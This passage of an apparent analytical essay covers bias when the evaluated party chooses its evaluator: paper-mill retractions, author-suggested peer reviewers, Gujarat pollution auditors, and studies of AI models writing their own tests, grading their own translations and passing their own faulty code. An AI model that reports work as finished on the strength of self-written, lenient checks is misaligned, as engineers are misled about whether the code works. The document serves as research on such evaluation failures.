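Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* had a similar problem more recently. In 2025 the publisher learned of possible manipulation in guest-edited special issues, and from June 2026 it retracted 120 papers, nearly all published in 2024 and 2025. The journal published almost 5,000 articles in 2023 and more than 9,600 in 2024. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that Elsevier did not respond to a question about this growth but said it had tightened its checks on guest editors.

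Fabian Wittmers, a researcher at Oregon State University, had reported 352 of the journal's articles as suspect. Only one was among the 120. Two random lists of those lengths from the roughly 20,000 articles of 2024 and 2025 would share about two articles. Wittmers worked from the published papers, while Elsevier could also see who had reviewed them and how, so they may have found different kinds of problems. The journal has retracted 11 more of his 352 for other reasons. Some of the remaining 340 may be sound, but the small overlap gives little reason to think that either search was close to complete.

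### How retractions concentrate around a few editors

Case reports can show how an editor comes to favour certain authors, but not how much of the problem such editors account for. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, tried to measure that share at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. Their data covered 276,956 articles published from 2006 to November 2023 and the 18,329 editors who accepted them. The journal had retracted 702 articles, and 2,241 had comments on PubPeer, where comments usually report a possible problem.

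For each editor, the researchers calculated how likely the editor's number of retractions was to occur by chance. Retraction rates vary from year to year, so they used a Poisson binomial test, which counts events that have different probabilities. Over the whole period, the journal retracted 0.25% of its articles. At that rate, an editor who handled 79 papers would have an average of 0.2 retractions, and 52 would be practically impossible by chance.

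Most cases are less clear, and with 18,329 editors some will look suspicious by chance. An editor with 15 papers, about the average, has less than a 4% chance of even one retraction, so the usual 5% threshold could flag an editor for a single retracted paper. Richardson and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the flagged editors.

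The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments. The researchers also counted editors whose own submissions went to flagged colleagues unusually often, which brought the total to 45, or 0.25% of all editors. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it retracted.

The 45 flagged editors handled about 3,600 articles, and the journal retracted about 212 of them, or 5.9%. It retracted about 490 of the 273,000 articles handled by everyone else, or 0.18%, so the rate for the flagged editors was about 33 times as high.

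That ratio was certain to be high because Richardson and colleagues chose many of these editors for their retractions. The 2022 investigation also inflated it, since the journal retracted about 100 papers because of who had handled and reviewed them. Even if all 100 came from flagged editors, leaving them out would still give a ratio of about 18. The test also treats retractions as independent, which they are not when a journal examines an editor's papers as a group. This makes the probabilities look more extreme than they should, though hardly enough to explain 52 retractions out of 79.

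A flag does not show that an editor was dishonest, because an honest editor might work in a field that sellers of fake papers target, or might trust the wrong reviewers. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check for differences between fields only in cell biology, where their conclusions held.

Other findings are harder to explain as carelessness. Of the 45 editors, 25 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group of editors, active between 2020 and 2023 at institutions in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal later retracted more than half of the papers they had accepted, with nearly identical notices. The researchers also found 21 authors whose papers went more often than chance would explain to editors flagged for retractions, although they could reliably identify only 8.8% of authors.

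Speed was a weaker signal than the case reports suggest. Richardson and colleagues flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but found only seven authors whose papers went to those editors unusually often. One of the researchers, a former *PLOS ONE* editor, recalls that the journal at first encouraged quick decisions. A fast review can start an investigation, as it did with Moon, but some fast editors were doing what the journal had asked.

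The same test also flagged 53 editors for retractions at the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. It flagged 84 conferences of the IEEE, an engineering society, for retractions and 183 for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms left by software used to disguise copied text. Hoch pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) that the researchers could study *PLOS ONE* partly because it names its editors and lets anyone download its records in bulk. Hindawi's records were public during the analysis, but Wiley no longer provides them.

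Some businesses sell access to journals. The Academic Research and Development Association, based in India, lists journals in which it guarantees publication, and it quoted Richardson prices between $250 and $500. Scopus, a large index of scientific literature, included 39 of the journals on the company's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them, compared with only 147 of 27,197 active journals overall. The company took a group of the dropped journals off its list in May 2021 and added others. Dropping a compromised journal from the index therefore did little to stop a seller who could move to another.

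### How fast the numbers are growing

Richardson and colleagues also estimated growth rates across science. They combined several experts' lists of papers suspected to come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell mass-produced papers, often with invented data. The table converts the estimated doubling times into growth over ten years.

| Papers per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
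|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 15 years | 1.6 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 7 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 8 times |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 100 times |

If these trends are real, fraud is growing much faster than the means of correcting it. Journals had retracted only 8,589 of 29,956 suspected paper-mill products, or 28.7%, and Richardson and colleagues expect the eventual share to be about a quarter. But the figures depend on how hard people look. Few researchers were searching for paper mills before the late 2010s, and better tools find more suspects each year. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been common and that only its detection is new. Suspected paper-mill products also did not necessarily have compromised reviews, since an honest reviewer can miss a fake paper.

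### What retraction counts leave out

Retraction counts include only detected cases, and a 2026 screening of cancer research suggests there may be many others. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a model that flagged papers whose titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted paper-mill products. The model flagged about 108,000 papers from Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley alone, while the Retraction Watch database held 47,387 retractions for all of science in March 2024. Such a resemblance is weak evidence against any one paper, so many of the flags are probably false alarms, but most would have to be wrong for the retraction count to be close to complete.

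Retraction rates may also differ between fields because of how closely people check their papers. Richardson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing six closely related areas of RNA biology. Journals published corrections for 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in every area, which suggests that readers checked them about equally. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at around 4% for research on long noncoding RNAs. This makes it more likely that some areas have more fraud, but doesn't prove it, because the people who hunt for fake papers may not be the ones who report ordinary errors.

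Retractions also come in batches after an investigation, and in 2023 most were in groups of more than ten. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, an earlier study of paper mills, covered 204 retractions whose notices mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of an article. Of these, 151 (74%) were part of mass retractions. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, reports that publishers often tell people who report groups of suspicious papers that they judge each article on its own merits. However, the batches suggest that publishers usually find problems in groups.

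A sudden rise in retractions may therefore mean only that one publisher decided to investigate. Hindawi retracted more than 10,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024, at least a fifth of all the retractions in the database by then. At *PLOS ONE*, the investigation that began in 2022 led to about 100 of 702 retractions. For most statistical purposes, the retractions from each investigation are closer to one observation than to hundreds or thousands.

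The recorded reasons also overlap, so it is hard to say what share of a field's retractions is due to compromised review. SAGE's 60 papers showed signs of review tampering, membership of the citation ring, or both. In its standard notice, Hindawi listed six problems, including irrelevant citations, meaningless content and manipulated peer review, and said that "one or more" of them applied. One such notice, *Retracted* (2023), withdrew an article about the counterfeiting of academic journals, but readers cannot tell from it whether anyone had tampered with that article's reviews.

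The notice also makes clear that Hindawi had not investigated whether the authors knew of or took part in the manipulation. Later studies can omit this caveat. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attributes Hindawi's 2023 retractions of 254 nursing papers to scientific misconduct. Someone probably did commit misconduct in most of those cases, but the notices do not establish that it was the authors.

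A retraction for compromised review also does not prove that a paper's findings are false. A SAGE spokesperson confirmed in Retraction Watch's *Author in 2014 peer review ring loses 3 papers* (2016) that the publisher withdrew papers if it had evidence that at least one author or reviewer belonged to the ring. SAGE refused to reinstate any of them, even for authors who might have known nothing about the ring. Hoch said that the *PLOS ONE* case was not about the content of the articles. Some of Hindawi's papers were plainly nonsense, but others may have reported sound work that no independent person had checked. A publisher could estimate how many of its retracted papers are sound by sending a random sample of them to new reviewers, mixed with ordinary papers from the same journals, without revealing which were which.

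## Comparisons of evaluators picked by the evaluated party and by others

Repeated studies have consistently found that reviewers suggested by a paper's authors are more favourable than reviewers chosen by editors. Most suggested reviewers are presumably real scientists who write their own honest reviews, but authors can still influence the verdict by naming people they expect to like the paper. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap comes from authors choosing friendly reviewers and how much comes from other differences between the papers or the reviewers.

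### Acceptance rates at *PLOS ONE*

In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied confidential records of 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012 at *PLOS ONE*. The journal required authors to suggest reviewers at the time, and editors obtained a review from at least one suggested reviewer for 41% of the manuscripts.

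| Who chose the reviewers | Manuscripts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The editor chose all of them | 4,556 | 67% |
| Some from each source | 2,596 | 79% |
| The authors suggested all of them | 762 | 89% |

Fifty-one manuscripts had at least one reviewer whom the authors had asked the journal to avoid. Among the rest, the journal rejected a third of the papers when the editor had chosen every reviewer and a ninth when the authors had suggested them all.

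However, editors did not choose between the two kinds of reviewer at random. An editor may use the author's suggestions when a paper seems clearly sound and search harder for reviewers when it looks doubtful. The papers sent to suggested reviewers would then have been better to begin with.

Comparing two reviewers of the same manuscript rules out the manuscript's quality as the reason one is more favourable. Acuna and colleagues placed recommendations on a scale with equal steps, from rejection through major and minor revision to acceptance. Across all manuscripts, author-suggested reviewers were 0.364 steps more favourable than other reviewers. In the 2,488 manuscripts that had both kinds of reviewer, the gap was 0.222 steps. The drop suggests that roughly 40% of the overall gap came from differences between manuscripts.

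The study also gives both gaps as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. This makes the drop look larger, from 0.415 to 0.22, because the first figure uses the standard deviation of individual scores and the second uses that of the differences between paired reviewers, which is larger. If both figures used the first standard deviation, the gap within manuscripts would be about 0.25.

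Even the 40% is a rough estimate, because the paired comparison leaves out every manuscript whose reviewers all came from one source. If the remaining 60% also applied to acceptance rates, suggested reviewers would account for about 13 of the 22 percentage points between the top and bottom rows of the table, but acceptance rates may not rise in proportion to scores.

Seniority does not seem to explain the gap. The suggested reviewers had a somewhat higher h-index, a measure based on how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. But reviewers with a higher h-index were, if anything, very slightly harsher. Authors with a high h-index also did not receive a larger share of their reviews from people they had suggested.

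### The same gap at other journals and in grant applications

Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006), in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, compared reviews of 100 manuscripts from BioMed Central's medical journals. Each manuscript had one reviewer suggested by its authors and one chosen by the editors. In the first round, 47 of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the editors' choices. Wager and colleagues also cite Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), who found nearly the same pattern in 329 submissions to ten biomedical journals. Among suggested reviewers, 57% recommended acceptance and 13% recommended rejection, compared with 46% and 24% of the others.

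In the study by Wager and colleagues, the gap had almost disappeared by the final round, after authors had responded to their reviews. By then, 65 suggested reviewers and 66 of the others recommended acceptance. The suggested reviewers had mostly been quicker to approve papers that the others approved after revision. Their quicker approval may do little harm when an editor has one reviewer of each kind, but a paper that went only to suggested reviewers might have been published without some of the revisions.

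These journals told authors and reviewers each other's names and published the signed reviews of accepted papers. This openness should make impersonating a reviewer riskier, so fabricated reviewers are unlikely to explain the gap, but it evidently did not stop real reviewers from being lenient.

Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, examined 800 reports from three BioMed Central journals to compare open review with the more common anonymous review. Under both systems, reviewers suggested by a manuscript's authors were more favourable than other reviewers. At two of the journals, about two-thirds of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 2% to 5% recommended rejection.

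*Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* goes further and posts the manuscript and the reviewers' comments online during review. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, found the same gap in 1,145 of the journal's reviews, covering 552 manuscripts. This only partly tests public review because the journal published the comments but not the ratings, although about 30% of reviewers included their ratings in their comments.

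Bornmann and Daniel report that reviewers chosen by editors rated papers "between 30% and 42% less favorably" than reviewers suggested by authors. These percentages describe odds. The odds of a worse rating rather than a better one were 30% to 42% lower for reviewers suggested by the author. The difference in average ratings was smaller than the percentages imply. On a scale from 1 (accept without changes) to 4 (reject), the average recommendation was 2.27 from suggested reviewers and 2.40 from the others. Acuna and colleagues found a difference of about 20 percentage points in acceptance and describe it as somewhat smaller than Bornmann and Daniel's, but the two figures are not comparable because one is in percentage points and the other is a change in odds.

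At this journal, too, the evidence is weaker when reviewers of the same manuscript are compared. For 135 papers with one reviewer of each kind, the two made the same recommendation in 67% of cases. The suggested reviewer was more favourable in 22% and less favourable in 11%. Suggested reviewers also rated significance, scientific quality and presentation slightly more favourably, but chance could explain these differences.

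*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers only whether the work is technically sound, and Acuna and colleagues expect the gap to be larger at journals that ask them to judge a paper's importance. The results from *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* do not support this. The gap there was 34% for scientific significance and 42% for scientific quality, which covers whether the methods are valid, so reviewers can apparently be as lenient about methods as about importance.

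*Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) made the largest comparison, using 38,250 reports that scored 12,294 grant proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation from 1 to 6. Reviewers nominated by the applicants gave an average score of 5.12, compared with 4.43 from reviewers chosen by the foundation. The gap of 0.69 fell to 0.53 in a model that allowed for repeated scores from the same reviewer and for the same applicant or proposal, and to 0.49 after further adjustment for factors such as research field, the applicant's age and the reviewer's country. By comparison, the adjusted gap between male and female applicants was 0.08.

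The foundation's staff had screened the nominated reviewers, excluding anyone who worked at the applicant's institution, had published with the applicant in the previous five years or was applying for money in the same round. Even so, a gap of half a point remained. Such checks can detect a shared employer, but not a friendship or a shared view of which questions matter. The study did not examine whether the higher scores led to more grants.

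### Favourable reviews and poor reviews

A lenient reviewer may still be careful, and several of these studies measured leniency and care separately. Wager et al. and Kowalczuk et al. used the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire on which trained raters score a review from 1 to 5 on points such as whether it discusses the methods, supports its comments with evidence and offers constructive advice. The raters did not know who had suggested the reviewer.

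By this measure, suggested reviewers and other reviewers wrote about equally good reviews. In the study by Wager and colleagues, suggested reviewers averaged 2.24 and the others 2.34, a difference that chance could easily produce. Schroter and colleagues found averages of 2.58 for suggested reviewers and 2.64 for the others. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no reliable difference at any of the three journals they studied.

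At *PLOS ONE*, by contrast, editors gave suggested reviewers slightly lower marks for quality than reviewers they had picked themselves (*d* = 0.08 across manuscripts and 0.13 within them). But the editors knew which reviewers they had picked, so they may have favored their own choices. Marking was also optional and came with hardly any instructions. The blinded studies are therefore better evidence on this point.

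However, the questionnaire measures how thorough a review is, not whether its criticisms are correct. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that it can't be used to judge whether a reviewer noticed a paper's flaws, since that takes specialist knowledge. A reviewer could write two pages of useful advice about the figures, miss a fatal error in the statistics and still score well. The reports that Moon wrote for his invented reviewers might also have scored fairly well.

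A better test would be to insert known errors into manuscripts and count how many each kind of reviewer finds. Without such a test, "similar quality" means only that suggested reviewers write as much substantive comment as other reviewers. Similar caution applies to a long, detailed report from an outside evaluator chosen by the company being evaluated, since the evaluator's leniency may show only in the conclusion.

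### Whether authors simply know the best experts

Authors may suggest favourable reviewers because they know who is best qualified to judge the work. Schwartz, Markel and colleagues (2026), writing as editors at *PLOS Computational Biology*, argue in *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission* that editors almost certainly know less than authors do about the authors' own specialty. A specialist might see the value of work that a reviewer from a neighbouring field would dismiss, in which case the suggested reviewers could be right and the others too harsh.

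Expertise alone doesn't easily explain the results. Specialists should also be better at spotting a hidden flaw or an old idea presented as new, and so should be harsher about some papers. Yet in the studies by Wager and Schroter, suggested reviewers recommended rejection about half as often as other reviewers. For expertise to produce that pattern, non-specialists would have to underrate papers much more often than they overrate them. Specialists should write better-informed reviews too, but the suggested reviewers' quality scores were no higher, although the questionnaire might miss this kind of insight.

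Bornmann and Daniel found that author-suggested reviewers were still more favourable than other reviewers after controlling for the number of citations each manuscript received in the three years after its year of publication. If the suggested reviewers had only been recognising good work sooner, the citations should have explained much of the difference. But citations are a crude measure of quality, and may be little evidence of whether a result is correct.

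An older study gives the defence some support. Earnshaw and colleagues (2000), as Wager and colleagues describe it, compared the two kinds of reviewer at a surgery journal. The journal told authors it would not use the suggested reviewers' reports to judge their papers, so they had little to gain from naming friends. The suggested reviewers were still more favourable, but only by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Authors may tend to suggest people who share their approach, even when they are not trying to influence the verdict. That would be closer to shared error than to favouritism, and asking authors to be honest would not prevent it.

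The Swiss foundation judged bias the more likely of the two explanations and stopped taking nominations in 2016. Severin and colleagues are more cautious and note that an observational study cannot settle the question. Expertise may explain part of the gap, but I see little reason in the studies to think it explains most of it.

Suggested reviewers are also less convenient than they look. At *PLOS ONE*, they accepted 46% of invitations, compared with 59% for reviewers whom editors had found. Both groups took equally long to reply and to finish their reviews. Schwartz and colleagues warn that authors often suggest the most prominent people in their field, who almost always decline. Suggestions save editors some searching, but Acuna and colleagues had no data on how much.

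The newest comparison that Schwartz and colleagues cite in their September 2026 advice is the 2022 *PLOS ONE* study. They accept its main finding but still want authors to suggest reviewers, because editors increasingly struggle to find anyone willing to review.

### How much weight editors give to suggested reviewers

An editor who knows that suggested reviewers are lenient can allow for it, much as Milgrom's buyer allows for a salesman's choice of data. There is some evidence that editors do this. At two of the journals that Kowalczuk and colleagues studied, the final decision followed the other reviewer's recommendation more closely than the suggested reviewer's. The editors rejected 30 manuscripts that the suggested reviewer had recommended accepting or revising and the other reviewer had recommended rejecting. They accepted only six that the suggested reviewer had recommended accepting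 and the other had recommended rejecting.

Editors could produce this pattern without discounting anyone's advice. If an editor rejects most papers that receive even one recommendation to reject, whoever it comes from, the other reviewer's recommendation will usually determine the decision, because suggested reviewers seldom recommend rejection. Distinguishing the two explanations would require enough cases in which the suggested reviewer was the harsher of the two, and these are rare.

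The evidence from other journals is mixed. At the third journal in the same study, the two kinds of reviewer did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the decision. According to Acuna and colleagues, Schroter and colleagues found that editors favoured neither side when the reviewers disagreed. Fox, Burns and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Author-Suggested Reviewers*, a study of an ecology journal, that suggested reviewers' more positive ratings improve a paper's chance of publication. Acceptance rates at *PLOS ONE* also suggest that any discount editors applied there was too small to cancel the leniency. When all the reviews come from suggested reviewers, the editor has no other opinion to compare them with. Bornmann and Daniel therefore recommend that an editor who uses a suggested reviewer add more than one independent reviewer.

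### A randomised test with pollution auditors

None of these studies assigned reviewers at random or knew the true quality of the papers, so a difference between two groups of reviewers cannot show which group was more accurate. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided both problems by using random assignment and having a second team measure factories' pollution again.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors need certification, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements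 they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
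- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the study's estimates.

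| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' readings were in that range, so some false reporting continued.

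Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good professional will report the same thing whoever is paying.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces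 it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The experiment shows that the arrangements between an evaluator and the party it evaluates can cause false reports, but not which arrangement matters most. Every plant in the reformed group had randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and just as it began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system.

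Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more work, even if a central fund paid the fee. An auditor could also collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for only taking away the evaluated party's choice of evaluator, which is roughly what a journal does when it stops asking authors to suggest reviewers.

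A journal could test how much the source of a reviewer changes the verdict by deciding at random, for each paper, whether to invite a reviewer the author suggested or one the editor found, provided the editor considered both suitable. Bornmann and Daniel warn that experiments on peer review can interfere with real decisions about people's work. But many editors already choose between the two kinds of reviewer with no fixed rule, so a random choice between two suitable people would add little risk. The journal would still need papers with known errors to find out which verdicts were right.

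## Experiments on models that write their own tests and answer keys

Researchers who study AI models can often tell which judgment was right, which is rarely possible in studies of peer review. They can take a test with a known answer key, replace its questions or answers with ones a model wrote, and see how the model's score changes. Models score higher on tests they write themselves. When the questions have definite answers, most of the gain comes from mistakes in the model's answer key.

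### How much a model gains from its own test

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test, with answers. All seven then took every test. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

A model can write an easy test, so raw scores from different tests are not comparable. The researchers therefore divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. A model that scores 66% when the average is 60% has a relative score of 1.10. Self-bias is then a difference between two relative scores:

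self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test of the same subject

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are fractions of the group's average accuracy, so if the group averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

Some of the models had probably seen the human-written tests during training, which raised their scores on those tests. This made their self-bias look too small and the other models' look too large. These effects cancel in the average because the seven models' relative scores average 1 on any test. The figure of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group average on tests they had written themselves.

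To find out where the gain came from, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one element of a test at a time.

| What the model supplied | The rest of the test | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | Another model reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human-written questions and answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |

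Wrong answers in the key account for 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three rows, which is larger than the self-bias measured directly, so the three effects must overlap. The row for choice of questions is also less certain than the others, because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered every model's questions. Having people do this would have taken too long.

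The result for answer keys matches the predicted effect of shared errors. Getting the answers from another source should therefore avoid most of the bias, even if the model still writes the questions.

### Combining several test writers

Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by having several models write a test together. The models pooled their lists of topics and reworded one another's questions. Each model then saw the others' answers and reasoning, and could correct its own answer key. The researchers merged the tests, taking more questions from the models whose tests gave results closest to those of the merged test.

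The experiments covered three subjects and two methods of writing tests. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on model-written and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens, the units of text by which developers usually pay for a model.

Merging the tests reduced self-bias the most. In mathematics, correcting individual tests lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100, merging them lowered it to 0.022, and weighting lowered it further to 0.014. Letting the models see one another's answers barely improved the answer keys, whose accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. The merged test still contained many wrong answers, but each model had written only a fraction of them. Without weighting, self-bias was 0.031 with three models writing tests and 0.008 with seven.

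Merging the tests does not reduce the effect of a mistake that all the writers make. The weighting could increase that effect, because a model that alone has the right answers will agree less with the merged test and so contribute fewer questions. The comparison with human-written tests suggests that shared mistakes did not badly distort the ranking of these models. But model-written tests are most tempting in subjects that lack a good human-written test, and there a developer could not make this comparison.

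### Translation tests, which have no answer key

A text can have many good translations, so a translation test needs a grader instead of an answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, examined what happens when one model both writes the texts and grades the translations. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which are also older models. The translations were from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. The researchers avoided more widely used languages because all three models translate them almost perfectly.

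Each model wrote 200 texts for each direction, all three models translated them, and the writer graded the results. The researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and measured self-bias as follows:

self-bias = average rank the model gives itself − average rank the other two models give it

A negative number means that the model favours itself. The table shows the average ranks for translations into English.

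| Who wrote and graded the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first, but the models agreed in how they ranked one another, with Gemini ahead of GPT and GPT ahead of Claude. Claude, which the other two ranked last, ranked itself first by the widest margin.

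Xu and colleagues then separated writing from grading. In one version, the translation-scoring program MetricX-QE graded the translations, so the model controlled only the texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the test and grades it | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models favoured themselves more when they also graded. The increase was large for Claude but small for GPT, whose bias came mostly from the texts. An outside grader would therefore have removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's. Other experiments address more directly why models grade their own work generously.

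The benefit of writing the texts is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues think it arises because the models are weak in these languages and rely on a few stock patterns, which differ from model to model. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's repeated phrases abnormally often, and a model tended to translate its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

To test this explanation, the researchers selected the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied of each model's 200 texts and used MetricX-QE as the grader. Self-bias went from −0.240 on the least varied texts to −0.170 on the most varied for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. More variety reduced the bias for all three models, but about two-thirds of it remained for Gemini and GPT.

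Gemini was the exception to the overall pattern on texts from Kurdish, with a self-bias of 0.005. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote more varied texts because more Kurdish material is available for training. This can only partly explain the result, since GPT and Claude still favoured themselves on Kurdish, by 0.150 and 0.425. When the models wrote their texts in English, which they handle well, self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.14, with no consistent direction.

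The formula measures how much the models disagree, without a ground truth to compare them against. If Claude was the best translator and the other two underrated it, its accurate rating of itself would look like bias. The results with MetricX-QE partly address this problem, because MetricX-QE is not one of the three competitors. Google built both Gemini and MetricX-QE, but MetricX-QE graded every test, so a constant preference for Gemini would cancel out.

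### How often agents' own tests accept faulty code

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. A unit test therefore contains both a test item and its answer. Coding agents routinely write such tests and usually treat a pass as a sign that they have finished.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, examined how reliable such a pass is. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests written by the projects' human developers, without telling the agent the result.

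The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those submitted after the agent had passed tests it chose itself. These rates imply that a passing run was only about 1.04 times as likely before a correct submission as before a faulty one, the same ratio as for the lenient grader in the theoretical example.

A model that rechecked disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Even if all those submissions had followed a passing run, correcting for them would raise the ratio only to about 1.2. An engineer therefore learns almost nothing from the final pass, though the agents' tests may still have been useful earlier, by exposing mistakes that the agents then fixed.

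The agents built on undetected mistakes, and a request failed about twice as often if the code beneath it already contained one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the series. They completed 59% when the researchers told them after each failure that verification had failed, without saying why, and allowed one repair. With repairs allowed, however, the share of series in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

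### Why the tests miss faults

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied how an agent's code influences the tests it writes. They collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the existing tests, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find. Each model then wrote tests for its own remaining programs.

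The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after its faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. Showing the model both the description and the code was almost as bad as showing it the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not solve the problem.

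There were enough tests written after the code, and they ran nearly every line of the programs. They often even made the faulty program produce its wrong output, but they lacked the right answer to compare it with. The evidence is that tests written from the description detected more faults, though they often triggered fewer. The coding agent in the shop example makes the same mistake when it writes the test for day 30.

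A fresh conversation helped even though the same model wrote the tests. Switching to a different model may add less than expected. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compared every pairing of four models as repairer and test writer on the task of repairing code after a software library changed. Tests written by the repairing model accepted 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% for tests written by another model. A weak model's tests were the larger problem, which suggests that the test writer's ability mattered more than its independence. However, the study also found that a model that misreads the instructions tends to write tests that fit its misreading, so the comparison doesn't rule out shared errors. The study covers only four models and one kind of task.

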